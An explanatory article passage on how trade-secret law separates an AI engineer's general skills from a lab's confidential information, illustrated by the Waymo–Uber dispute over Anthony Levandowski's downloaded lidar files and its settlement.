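Engineers may use their general skills at any later employer, including, under California law, a direct competitor. These skills include recognising an unstable training run, dividing a model among thousands of chips and judging which small experiments will hold up at full size.

Trade-secret law covers specific information. Under California's statute, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't generally know it and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. At an AI lab, this would normally include unpublished code, the parameters of a proprietary model, the exact mixture of training data and the detailed results of private experiments. American courts have generally treated memorised secrets the same way as copied ones.

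An engineer's judgement is hardest to separate from a lab's trade secrets when it comes from a failed experiment. Suppose a lab spends $20 million to learn that a promising training method fails in very large models. An engineer who moves to a rival may have learned from this to be sceptical of similar methods, which is part of good judgement. But the result itself can be a trade secret, because knowing it would save the rival $20 million. Engineers can't forget such a result, so new employers often tell recruits to bring no documents and sometimes keep them off closely related projects at first.

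Many of these secrets lose value quickly. A setting that improved a model in August may be obsolete by the next spring, and labs publish some of what they know. After Meta released the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2, for example, any rival could study its design, though not all the data and methods behind it. The general knowledge that an engineer is free to use is the most likely to remain useful.

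Nothing in the reporting suggests that Tulloch took confidential material from Meta or that Meta has accused him of doing so. The best-documented dispute in AI over such an accusation concerned self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on Google's self-driving project, resigned in January 2016 and started Otto, a self-driving truck company. Uber bought Otto that August. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which sued Uber in February 2017.

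Waymo alleged in its complaint that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before he resigned, including designs for lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving vehicles use to detect their surroundings. It therefore did not need to object to his working on such vehicles. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and fired Levandowski in May 2017.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, on the fifth day of the trial. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use its confidential information. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said he did not believe any trade secrets had reached the company. In 2020 Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, a document that tracked the progress of Google's project, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

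Waymo and Uber settled before a verdict, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used Waymo's designs. The public did not learn how much useful knowledge had moved from Waymo to Uber, despite a year of litigation and thousands of files as evidence.
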